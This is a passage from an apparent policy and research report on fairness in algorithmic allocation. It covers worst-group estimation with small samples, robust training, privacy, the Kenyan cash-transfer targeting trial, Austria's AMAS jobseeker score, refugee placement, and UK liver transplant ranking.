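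In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in false negative rates, the share of readmitted patients whom the model failed to flag. They attribute this to the small samples and do not treat it as evidence that the model served everyone equally well. Small samples can also make the confidence intervals wrong. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that the standard formula fails for very small groups, and that resampling the data, a common alternative, usually does too.

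Borderline verdicts can also change with the numerical settings used to run a model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared fairness audit verdicts when the same model ran under different settings. Of the 17 verdicts where the interval included the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

*Pooling* uses information from other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. In a simple version, the developer moves each group's score towards the average, moving it further when the group has fewer cases. Suppose true accuracies typically vary by 3 points around an average of 90%. A group of 50 with a measured accuracy of 80% would then get an estimate of about 87%, while a group of 500 with the same measured accuracy would get about 82%.

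Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible method, which also learns from groups that share an attribute, such as other women or other people over 80. On the diabetes data it was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. But pooling data this way introduces bias. If a small group really is served far worse than similar groups, its problem will look milder than it is, and this is the kind of group that the worst-group objective is supposed to protect.

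The simplest remedy is to set a minimum group size, as users can do in *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for testing medical and other models. A minimum of 25 would exclude nearly half of the 32 diabetes groups, and the model could then fail those patients completely without affecting its worst-group score. Merging small groups into an "other" category keeps the patients in the data but may combine people with little in common.

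Similar problems arise in training when a method such as group DRO relies on a few examples to represent a whole group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that leading methods did very badly when the minority group's training and test examples were divided differently. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore prepares the model for a range of plausible data within each group as well as different mixtures of groups.

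### Protecting groups that nobody has named

A developer may not know who belongs to which group, or which groups matter. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that protects every group above a chosen size without identifying any of them.

Suppose ten people have losses of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 and 8. The two highest losses average 7, so no group of two or more people can have an average loss above 7. A model that lowers this figure therefore lowers the highest average loss possible for any group with at least 20% of the population. Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version, which ignores losses below a threshold and weights the others by how far they exceed it. With a threshold of 2, the people with losses of 6 and 8 would get weights of 4 and 6.

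In a test on an autocomplete system for tweets, the method raised median satisfaction among people typing in African-American English, the minority dialect, from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The share of them willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly among people typing in the majority dialect. These figures come from simulations based on survey answers.

However, the guarantee can be almost meaningless. If a model misclassifies 20% of people, the worst-off 20% are all people it misclassified, so the guarantee is only that no group's error rate exceeds 100%. These people may also have nothing else in common. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the groups it protects may not be those that have suffered discrimination.

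Later work on *multi-group learning* takes a long list of groups, which can overlap, and seeks a single model that does nearly as well in each group as the best available rule for that group alone. A group that is hard to predict under any rule therefore does not count as badly served, whereas it might dominate a worst-group objective. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) proves that the number of groups affects the error bound only through its logarithm, so going from 32 groups to 59,049 roughly triples that term. *Shaky Prepend* (2026) further reduces the amount of data needed. These methods still require someone to list the groups or the attributes that define them.

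### Minorities and mislabelled cases

A method that concentrates on high losses may fit the model to errors in the data. In the ten-person example, the loss of 8 could belong to someone the model serves badly, or to someone whose record contains the wrong answer. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can resemble a minority group. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that such methods performed poorly and unstably on large real datasets, and identified outliers as a direct cause.

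Their remedy is to leave out a small share of the highest losses before looking for the worst-served people. Dropping the 8 in the example leaves 6 and 2 as the highest losses, with an average of 4. This helps if the 8 was a recording error, but if it belonged to someone in a very small minority, the remedy leaves out the person who most needed protection.

Another reply is that errors in the data are scattered, while members of a minority tend to share features. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) train a second model to predict where the first will make errors, and give extra weight only to the regions it finds. They measure how often the first model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and compare results for the group with the lowest score.

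| Dataset | Ordinary training | Weighting by loss | Weighting by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 86.7 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| LSAC (law school) | 79.0 | 68.3 | 79.8 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67.4 | 61.6 | 65.8 |

*Score of the worst-served group, in per cent. "Weighting by loss" is the better of two versions of Hashimoto and colleagues' method.*

Weighting by region avoided the large losses that weighting by loss caused in two datasets, but it did not beat ordinary training on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the COMPAS labels are noisy, and race was also harder to infer from the other features in that dataset. When they added wrong labels to the Adult data, both methods performed worse.

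*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) replies similarly that mislabelled cases produce erratic losses during training, while minority cases produce consistently high ones. Its method held up when the researchers mislabelled 10% or 20% of images at random. But real errors may not be random, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a harder test, with up to 60% of the labels wrong in minority groups and none wrong elsewhere. Because these errors also follow a pattern, looking for patterns may not be enough to separate them from a real minority. Checking some of the original records would be more direct.

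### Why a minimum is harder to keep private

An allocation can reveal sensitive information, such as who is poor, ill or from a minority. *Differential privacy* limits this risk by adding random noise, so that changing one person's data has little effect on the probability of any result. The amount of noise depends on how much one person's data could change the result before noise is added.

Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 1. In a population of 1,000, one person can change the mean by at most 0.001, so a little noise is enough to hide any one person's effect. But if everyone is at 0.5 and one person falls to 0, the minimum falls to 0. Hiding that change would take so much noise that the published minimum would be nearly useless. Jacobsen and Kohli give this sensitivity as their reason for maximising total welfare, and leave private versions of maximin to future work.

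People's privacy is easier to protect when an institution publishes group means. One person can change the mean of a group of 200 by at most 0.005, but the mean of a group of 5 by as much as 0.2. The smallest group therefore limits how accurately the institution can publish the lowest group mean. Jacobsen and Kohli find that an aid agency can keep people's membership of a unit private with little loss if no unit is too small.

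Private training can also conflict with group DRO. The usual private method caps, or *clips*, each example's influence on the model and then adds noise, while group DRO increases the influence of examples from badly served groups. If a group with 5% of the data gets half the total weight, each member's influence should be ten times as large as under equal weighting, but clipping may remove most of the increase.

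Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, derive an error bound that grows with the number of groups. For a fixed amount of data, doubling the number of groups multiplies the part of the bound due to sampling by about 1.4 and doubles the part due to privacy.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) presents an algorithm that draws more examples from badly served groups at each step instead of multiplying individual influence. It also adjusts each group's cap to keep the privacy guarantee the same for all.

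| Dataset | Mean of group accuracies, standard | Mean of group accuracies, new | Worst group, standard | Worst group, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one made rare | 84.8 | 86.3 | 20.4 | 75.2 |
| CelebA photographs | 67.8 | 75.9 | 16.7 | 64.4 |
| Bank fraud | 50.0 | 57.8 | 0.9 | 46.3 |

*Test accuracy in per cent under private training.*

Private training can therefore do far better for the worst-served group than the standard method. But 46.3% is still a poor result for detecting fraud, and extremely small groups still have limited influence. The privacy guarantee also protects a person's features and outcome but not their group membership, which may be the most sensitive fact about them.

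### Legal limits on using group membership

The law may prevent developers from collecting the data these methods need. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other characteristics, apart from listed exceptions such as explicit consent. The prohibition does not cover sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk systems to process the prohibited categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. Providers had to restrict access to the data and delete them after correcting the bias.

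US rules vary by sector. In 2020, the credit rule quoted by Lahoti and colleagues barred lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions generally for information needed to test compliance with fair-lending law. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of those same characteristics. The Act does not specifically address using group labels during training and then applying one model and one cut-off to everyone, as minimax training allows.

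## Giving scarce help to the neediest or to those it helps most

Most programmes that ration help collect data on need but not on how much the help would benefit each person. A poverty score estimates how little a household has, and an unemployment score estimates how long someone will be out of work. To estimate benefit, an agency has to compare people who received help with similar people who did not, ideally in a randomised trial. Few programmes have run a trial large enough to show who benefits more than others, though a cash-transfer programme in Kenya has.

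### The Kenyan cash-transfer trial

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) asked whether the poorest households in a cash transfer programme were also those that gained most. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, ran the programme in Siaya County, a poor rural area in western Kenya. Households with thatched roofs, 35 to 40% of the total, were eligible. Each eligible household in the chosen villages received about $1,000 in three instalments. Adjusted for local prices, as all the following amounts are, this was $1,871, or three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year.

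The trial covered 653 villages, and the researchers chose at random which would get the cash programme. They surveyed households beforehand and again 9 to 31 months after payments were due to begin. The analysis uses 4,749 eligible households from both groups of villages.

Nobody can observe the same household both with and without the cash, so the researchers had to predict each household's need and gain. In the working paper that preceded the article, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure:

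1. Split the households at random into five parts and set one part aside.
2. Use the other four parts to train a model that predicts consumption per person without the cash. Its inputs are 16 facts from the first survey, such as household size, livestock and whether the respondent is a widow.
3. Use the same four parts to train a *causal forest*. This method sorts households into small sets with similar characteristics and compares, within each set, those that got the cash with those that did not. The difference is the predicted gain.
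4. Apply both models to the part set aside. Label the half with the lowest predicted consumption as most deprived, and the half with the highest predicted gain as most impacted.

The researchers set aside each part in turn and repeated the whole procedure with 150 random splits. They then measured actual consumption and gains in the groups the models had selected. This check matters because the cases a model predicts to be extreme tend to include its errors.

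The two rankings mostly disagreed. Only 26% of the most deprived half also belonged to the half that gained most in consumption, compared with the roughly 50% expected if need and gain were unrelated. For income the overlap was 45%, so the conflict was weaker.

| | Most deprived half | Most impacted half |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per person without the cash | about $500 | about $910 |
| Gain in the household's yearly consumption | $247 | $405 |
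| People in the household | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Households headed by a woman | 43% | 20% |
| Households with a widowed respondent | 36% | 12% |

Household size was by far the best predictor of both need and gain. Larger households consumed more per person without the cash and gained more from it. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that these households share costs more easily and can spare someone for a risky but profitable venture. The households that gained most were also more likely both to have taken out a loan and to have been refused one, which may mean that they had good investments in mind but too little money to make them.

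Because of the link with household size, it matters whether gains are counted per household or per person. Every household got the same sum, whatever its size. Dividing the gains in the table by household size gives roughly $83 per person in the most deprived half and $67 in the most impacted half. The average-welfare objective still favours the larger households, because it adds up everyone's gains and each transfer costs the same. An agency that paid per person might face a different trade-off, which this trial cannot measure.

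Results for food follow the same pattern. The most deprived half gained about as much as the most impacted half on an index of food security built from questions about skipped meals and hunger. But total household spending on food rose by $73 in the most deprived half, compared with $131 in the most impacted half.

The difference in need is also much better established than the difference in gain. The value of household assets, for example, rose by $154 in the most deprived half and by $188 in the most impacted half, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, running from $123 less to $58 more for the most deprived. The interval for the difference in consumption gains also included zero when the researchers repeated that analysis with other predictors or other training data.

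### How strongly a planner must favour the poor

Suppose a planner can pay half of the eligible households and chooses those whose payment would raise social welfare most. Haushofer and colleagues score each person's consumption y as

W(y) = (1 − e^(−λy)) / λ

and add up the scores of everyone in the village. This applies to consumption the kind of exponential weighting that Rigobon applied to prediction errors. At λ = 0 the score is consumption itself, so the planner follows the average-welfare objective. As λ rises, an extra dollar counts for more if it goes to a poorer person. For two people $400 apart, which is about the gap between the two halves, the poorer person's dollar counts e^(400λ) times as much.

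| λ | Weight on a dollar for someone $400 poorer | Share of the most deprived half paid | Share of the most impacted half paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | about 400 | 96% | 29% |

*The planner's best choice when welfare is measured by consumption.*

Other researchers estimated a λ of about 0.001 from people's choices between gambles in a Nairobi laboratory. Using attitudes to risk this way assumes that a planner should choose as people would if they did not know which household they would belong to. Someone with a λ of 0.001 would accept a certain $49 in place of a coin toss for $100. At 0.0075 they would accept $41, and at 0.015, $33. A planner may dislike inequality more than ordinary people dislike risk.

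At λ = 0.001, the best choice is a mix of households that leaves out nearly half of the most deprived. The planner pays almost all of the most deprived only if a dollar for the poorer person counts about 20 times as much as a dollar for the richer one. Even at a weight of 400, 4% of payments go to other households, or 19% with income as the measure. If the worst-off group is defined as the most deprived half, the worst-group objective would send every payment to that half.

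The alpha-fairness formula gives similar mixtures. The researchers shifted the scale so that the lowest predicted consumption was $200 per person. At α = 1, the planner would pay 43% of the most deprived half and 78% of the most impacted half. At α = 4, the shares are 64% and 59%. A different shift would change these figures, because alpha fairness depends on where zero is set.

If the planner must pay either the whole most deprived half or the whole most impacted half, much less inequality aversion is enough to favor the most deprived. The most impacted half gained 1.64 times as much as the most deprived half, so if everyone were at their half's average, paying the most deprived would be better once a dollar for them counted more than 1.64 times as much as a dollar for the most impacted. That happens at a λ of about 0.0012, just above the Nairobi estimate. The calculation is rough because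 it ignores variation within each half, but it shows that the case against paying only the most deprived depends heavily on the alternative. A planner with moderate inequality aversion might prefer paying the most deprived to paying the most impacted, and still do better with a mixture of the two.

The study's conclusion changed between versions. The abstract of the 2022 working paper described targeting by deprivation alone as generally unattractive, "even when the social planner's preferences are highly redistributive". The 2025 article makes an exception for a planner whose preferences are "extremely redistributive". At λ = 0.015, the planner sent 64% of payments to households outside the most deprived half in the working paper, but only 4% in the published results. The working paper included this value of λ in a conventional range, whereas the published version calls it extreme. Citations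 of the study for the claim that even a strongly egalitarian planner should look beyond the poorest therefore rely on the superseded version.

A simpler prediction method would have hidden the conflict, and an agency relying on it could have believed it was serving both objectives at once. When Haushofer and colleagues used ordinary linear regression, 59% of the households it labelled most deprived were also among those it labelled most impacted. It predicted that the half it labelled most impacted would gain $821, but they gained $351. The working paper suggests this is because regression estimates gain by subtracting predicted consumption without the cash from predicted consumption with it. If the prediction without the cash is too low, the household looks poorer than it is and its gain looks larger.

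Every dollar transferred in the trial raised local economic activity by about $2.50, so households that received nothing also benefited. The researchers found no reliable sign that some kinds of household benefited more than others from their neighbours' cash, but they could not test directly which recipients' cash benefited their neighbours most. The area also had little inequality, and most households owned land. Where the gap between rich and poor is wider, the poorest could be in greater need, and how much more others gain from the cash than the poorest do could also be larger. The working paper cites other researchers who found no trade-off in a cash programme in Niger.

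Paying those who gain most can also deepen disadvantage. Widows and households with few working-age adults gained less, perhaps because they had fewer opportunities to invest. Haushofer and colleagues therefore suggest looking at a country's programmes together. Cash could go to the households that gain most from it while the poorest get a different kind of help, or help that lasts longer, though this is fair to the poorest only if the other programme exists.

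### Jobseekers with middling prospects

AMAS, the Austrian scoring system for jobseekers, used people's job prospects in place of estimates of how much they would gain from help. The employment service assumed that help would make the most difference to people with middling prospects, so it planned to give them most of the support.

AMAS estimated each person's chance of finding work from characteristics including age group, sex, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, employment history and the regional labour market, according to a judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The system did not consider motivation, debts, addiction or housing. Under the plan described in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020), people with more than a 66% chance of at least three months'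 work in the next seven months would count as having high prospects and get less support. An outside organisation would look after people with low prospects.

The case for withdrawing support from the high group is partly arithmetic. A person with a 90% chance of finding work can gain at most 10 percentage points from any programme, while someone with a 20% chance could in principle gain 80. The belief that programmes do little for the low group therefore had no arithmetic basis and had to be tested against evidence. Eppel and colleagues later found support for it in training by outside providers, but not in job creation or course subsidies.

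The employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, uses the same kind of prediction to opposite effect. According to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), it contacts the people with the highest risk scores first. A first phone call is cheap, so Flanders loses little if the call doesn't help. Austria was rationing expensive courses, so the size of the gain mattered more.

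Much of the public dispute was about how the score treated women. A published version of the scoring formula deducted 0.14 points for being a woman and counted care duties only for women. The head of the service defended this as a realistic picture of a harsh labour market. Allhutter and colleagues reply that choosing data, categories and methods already involves value judgements, and that a score based on personal characteristics treats unemployment as a problem of individuals when it may be a problem of the economy.

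Support was greatest for the medium group, so a lower score could lead to more help. The published formula was a logistic regression that deducted 0.14 for women, which lowered their estimated odds of finding work by 13%. A man with a 68% chance of finding work in the short term would be in the high group, while a woman with the same record would have a 65% chance and be in the medium group, where she could expect more help. If the long-term formula also deducted points for women, it would move some of them from the medium group to the low one, where they could expect less help.

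*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to test the model's fairness on real data, using records of young jobseekers in Vienna. The model misclassified more than 30% of them. It also tended to place women wrongly in the high group, and those women would have lost support because the model overestimated their job prospects. Most standard bias corrections reduced the problem with little or no loss of accuracy.

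They also point out that the service wastes money when it gives a course to someone who would have found work anyway, but refusing a course to someone who needed it harms the jobseeker far more. A service that judges its model only by overall accuracy counts the two errors equally.

The legal dispute concerned data protection. The service piloted the system briefly in autumn 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it from that date, objecting that no law clearly authorised this kind of profiling and that busy advisers might simply adopt the computer's score. A federal court overturned the ban in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) annulled that judgment three years later, and the case had to be heard again.

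In September 2025 the federal court again ruled in the service's favour, and its ruling relied on advisers' ability to override the score. The authority may still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound, but the outcome will make little difference to AMAS because the project remains closed. The service's head, Johannes Kopf, said that deleting the data had destroyed almost all of a roughly €2.5 million investment, and that such a tool would probably use AI today, VOL.AT reported. The courts did not have to decide whether people with middling prospects should come first, so a successor to AMAS would face that question again.

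### Placing refugees where they are likely to find work

Refugee placement differs in that everyone gets a place, but room is scarce in the towns where a particular person would do well. Many host countries decide where newly arrived refugees live, and the choice affects their chances of finding a job. Researchers have developed algorithms that predict each person's chance of employment in each location and then assign people to maximize average employment.

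The average can rise while some groups lose. Suppose two towns each have room for 50 refugees, and two groups of 50 arrive. Everyone in group X has a 60% chance of finding work in the first town and 40% in the second. In group Y, 20 people have a 38% chance in the first town and 20% in the second, while the other 30 have a 30% chance in either.

| Assignment | Employment in X | Employment in Y | Overall |
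|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| Highest average | 60% | 26% | 43% |
| Highest average, with Y no worse off than at random | 56% | 29.6% | 42.8% |

The first town raises the job chances of X's members by 20 percentage points and of 20 people in Y by 18, so maximizing average welfare gives X every place there. Y then does worse than it would have by lottery. To prevent this, the authorities can swap ten members of X for ten of the people in Y who would benefit from the first town. Each swap gives up only 2 points of one person's chance of a job, so ensuring that Y does no worse than by lottery lowers overall employment by 0.2 points. The loss is small because the algorithm can choose which members of Y to move.

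In *Group Fairness in Dynamic Refugee Assignment*, Freund and colleagues study this problem with real data from the United States and the Netherlands. They found that maximising average employment had very different effects on groups defined by country of origin, age or education, and could leave some worse off. Their method lets the authorities choose a guarantee, such as requiring that every group do at least as well as under random assignment, or maximising employment in the group that does worst.

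The authorities must place people as they arrive, without knowing who will come later, and a later arrival may need a good place more than the person who already has it. Freund and colleagues deal with this by giving each location a penalty, which is larger where room is scarce, and by adding weight to the employment of groups that would otherwise fall short of their guarantee. Each arrival goes to the location where the weighted chance of employment minus the penalty is highest. In their simulations, the group guarantees lowered total employment by only about 1 or 2%.

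These losses are relative to an algorithm that already aims for high employment, and they depend on predicted chances of finding work. If the predictions are inaccurate for a small group, a guarantee based on them may not hold in practice. Employment is also only one measure of how well a refugee fares, and a placement that separates someone from relatives could score well on it.

### When individual prediction is worth its cost

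Predicting individual need costs money that could pay for more help. An agency has to collect data, build and maintain a model, and train staff to use it. In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only If Inequality Is Low* (2024), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt compare this with the much simpler policy of using averages to find the worst-off schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods and helping people there. In their model, predicting individual need works better only if inequality between these units is low and the budget is high.

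Suppose a district has ten schools of 100 pupils each, 200 of the 1,000 pupils are at risk of dropping out, and the district can afford 100 tutoring places. Assessing every pupil would identify all those at risk but would cost as much as 40 places. If each school has 20 at-risk pupils, the district should assess every pupil, because it could then tutor 60 at-risk pupils. Giving all 100 places to one school would reach only 20.

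Now suppose that one school has 80 pupils at risk, another has 60, a third has 20, and the remaining 40 are spread over the other seven. Giving every place to the worst-off school reaches 80 at-risk pupils, more than the 60 the district could tutor after assessing everyone. The result reverses if the district has money for 300 places. It can then assess all the pupils and tutor all 200 who are at risk, while filling the three worst-off schools reaches only 160.

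Shirali and colleagues find that the result holds for a wide range of prediction costs, and when some people benefit from help more than others. The result fits the comparison by Jacobsen and Kohli described earlier, in which targeting whole units also did better when budgets were small and inequality was high. The simple policy has a practical drawback, which is that it never reaches a pupil in need at a good school. Someone who cares about the worst-off person may object to that even where the policy helps more people in need overall.

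An agency that has already decided to predict individual need must still choose how accurate to be. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare a better model with the capacity to screen more people, where screening means looking at someone's case to see whether they need help. They judge a system by V, the share of the worst-off people whom it screens. They measure accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. The *prediction-access ratio* is then

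(rise in V from screening more people) / (rise in V from raising R²)

for a given increase in each. The agency should expand screening if the ratio is greater than the cost of the extra screening divided by the cost of the better model.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population and can screen 20%, using a model with an R² of 0.25. If outcomes and errors follow normal distributions, it finds 43.6% of them. Raising R² by 0.2, to 0.45, increases this to 54.4%. Raising capacity by 0.2 instead, so that the agency can screen 40% of the population, increases it to 69.0%. The extra screening adds 25.4 percentage points and the better model adds 10.8, so more screening is the better choice unless it costs more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

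Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that for small, equal increases the ratio is at least 1 over most of the range in which real systems operate. This holds, for example, when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the group the agency wants to find makes up 3% to 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than that group. When capacity is very small, the ratio can become very large, because even with an excellent model the agency can see only a few people.

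Better prediction matters most when R² is near zero or near 1. When it is near zero, the agency is screening almost at random, so even a crude model helps a great deal. When it is near 1 and the agency has just enough capacity for everyone in need, only the remaining errors keep it from finding them all. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore call prediction a "first and last-mile effort".

They tested this on administrative records of 274,515 German jobseekers who became unemployed between 2010 and 2015. The model predicted how many days each spell would last, up to two years. It reached an R² of 0.15 on later cases, which is typical for predictions of life outcomes. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of these long-term cases, and screening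 25% would find 56%. The office would have to screen about 40% to find three-quarters of them.

The records also show that a complex model may add little. A decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper, had an R² about 5% lower than the main model's. It lost between 1 and 8% of the value, depending on capacity. An office could make up for this loss by screening a few more people, and its staff could explain the tree to a jobseeker.

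The ratio favours screening partly because it assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. This is reasonable for a short interview, but if "screening" means handing out a cash transfer from a fixed budget, each payment to a better-off household is one that a poor household does not get. The measure also counts everyone below the cut-off equally, so someone who will be out of work for thirteen months counts as much as someone who will be out for two years. Equal increases in capacity and R² may not be equally feasible either. An office can hire more advisers, but there may be no known way to raise R² from 0.15 to 0.25.

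## Organs and ventilators: saving the most life or treating the sickest

Someone who misses out on a cash transfer or training course can often apply again, but a patient who misses out on a liver may die before the next one arrives. Transplant services therefore have to decide openly whether to favour the patients in most danger or those whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

### Three ways to rank patients for a liver

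A service can rank patients by how soon they would die without a transplant, by how long they would live after one, or by the difference between the two. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, follow the UK's health service in calling these urgency, utility and benefit. In this report's terms, urgency measures need and benefit is gain.

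Most countries have ranked patients by urgency, partly because survival after a transplant is hard to predict. The usual measure is MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which uses a few medical variables to estimate how likely a patient is to die on the waiting list. The United States uses it for patients aged 12 and over, according to UNOS's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*. In the UK until 2018, a donated liver went first to the local transplant centre, and most centres used UKELD, a score similar to MELD, to pick their sickest suitable patient.

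The scheme that replaced this in March 2018 ranks patients across the whole country by a Transplant Benefit Score. For each patient and each available liver, two statistical models predict the patient's chance of being alive on every day of the next five years, one with the transplant and one without it. The score is

Σ (chance of being alive with this liver − chance of being alive without a transplant), summing over about 1,826 days

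Adding up a patient's chances of being alive on each day gives the number of days they can expect to live within the five years. A patient who can expect 1,600 days with a transplant and 300 without one scores 1,300. A patient who can expect 1,700 days with a transplant and 1,200 without one scores 500, and ranks second despite the better outlook after surgery.

Before adopting the score, statisticians tested the alternatives on the 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013 and that year's 629 donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the results.

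| Rule | Patients who died or became too ill for a transplant | Years lived by all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme then in use | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Greatest benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit added only 75 more years of life than ranking by need, or 1.4%, and prevented no further deaths. The two rules probably choose many of the same patients, because patients' survival varies much less after a transplant than without one. Choosing the patients with the best outlook after surgery did far worse, since many of them would have lived for years without a new liver.

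The need rule in this test also excluded patients whose predicted chance of surviving five years after the transplant was 50% or less. Hann and Neuberger (2023), in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, trace this limit to a small group of experts in 1999 and call it arbitrary but useful. Without it, a sickest-first rule could give livers to people whom a transplant would barely help, and favouring need would save less life overall.

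Most centres were already choosing their sickest patients under the old scheme, so changing the objective cannot explain most of the predicted improvement. National ranking and better predictions are more likely causes.

The score does not cover every liver, so the UK uses need and waiting time alongside gain. Under the NHSBT policy in force since October 2025, patients with sudden liver failure come first, in order of waiting time. Of the livers that reach the ordinary list, a random draw reserves 10% for people with less common conditions, known as variant syndromes, who are also ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped, rather than from brain death, go to transplant centres, most of which choose the patient in greatest need. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

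### Deaths and survival under the new scheme

Allen, Taylor and colleagues evaluated the first two years in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, when the service used the score to offer 68% of livers from brain-death donors. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly (p < 0.0001), and patients survived longer from the day they joined the list (p = 0.005). Survival after transplantation did not worsen.

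This comparison of the years before and after the change cannot separate the effect of the score from that of offering livers nationally, which began on the same day. The improvement has also been uneven. Before the scheme, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. That share has ranged from 6 to 12% since, in a period that includes the pandemic. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

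### Age and the five-year limit

A rise in average survival can hide losses for some patients, and the main complaint about the score concerns younger patients. Researchers examined this complaint using records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, supplemented with synthetic data. All were ill enough to join the waiting list. The younger and older patients had equally severe liver disease by the standard measures, but very different benefit scores.

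| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| MELD | 16 | 16 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, in days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost the whole gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the age groups, while predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days. Some older patients could score highly enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild to join the list. Many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease, to expect an offer. Neither the US system nor Eurotransplant, which serves several European countries, gave priority by age in this way.

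If older patients really do die three times as fast without a transplant, ranking them ahead is consistent with the score's objective, and a sickest-first rule using the same prediction would also rank them ahead. MELD and UKELD would then miss part of what puts older people at risk. But the prediction may be wrong. For example, patients leave the waiting-list data when they receive a liver, so analysts never learn how long they would have lived without one. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in these data could make the predicted benefits inaccurate.

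After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became equal across ages. This could count as a success under the worst-group objective if patients are grouped by age and the measure is death on the list.

The five-year limit is a separate problem. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 9 months without one and 12 years with one. The lifespans without a transplant are close to the medians in the table. Counting only the first five years, the younger patient gains 2.5 years and the older one gains 4.25. Over their whole lives, the younger patient gains 27.5 years and the older one gains 11.25.

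Both calculations serve the average-welfare objective and measure welfare in years of life. They give opposite answers because the first leaves out every year after the fifth. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups object that this five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. They ask the service to give more weight to later years now that it has more data.

However, a slightly longer limit might change little. Over ten years, the younger patient in the example gains 7.5 years and the older one 9.25. The difference is still 1.75 years because, with a transplant, both would be alive throughout the extra five years. The younger patient moves ahead only when the limit exceeds 13.75 years. The original models used patients who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, so when the scheme began, nobody in the data had been followed for that long, and a lifetime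 score would have to be extrapolated.

### Which patient is the worst off

A sickest-first rule would also leave room for disagreement, because patients can be badly off in different ways. A third patient in the example could be a 45-year-old whose liver disease causes unbearable itching but who would live for 8 years without a transplant and 25 with one.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 45, with itching | Aged 65 | First in line |
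|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 2.5 | 8 | 0.75 | Aged 65 |
| Quality of life now, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Aged 45 |
| Age at death without a transplant | 32.5 | 53 | 65.75 | Aged 30 |
| Years gained within five years | 2.5 | 0 | 4.25 | Aged 65 |
| Years gained over a lifetime | 27.5 | 17 | 11.25 | Aged 30 |

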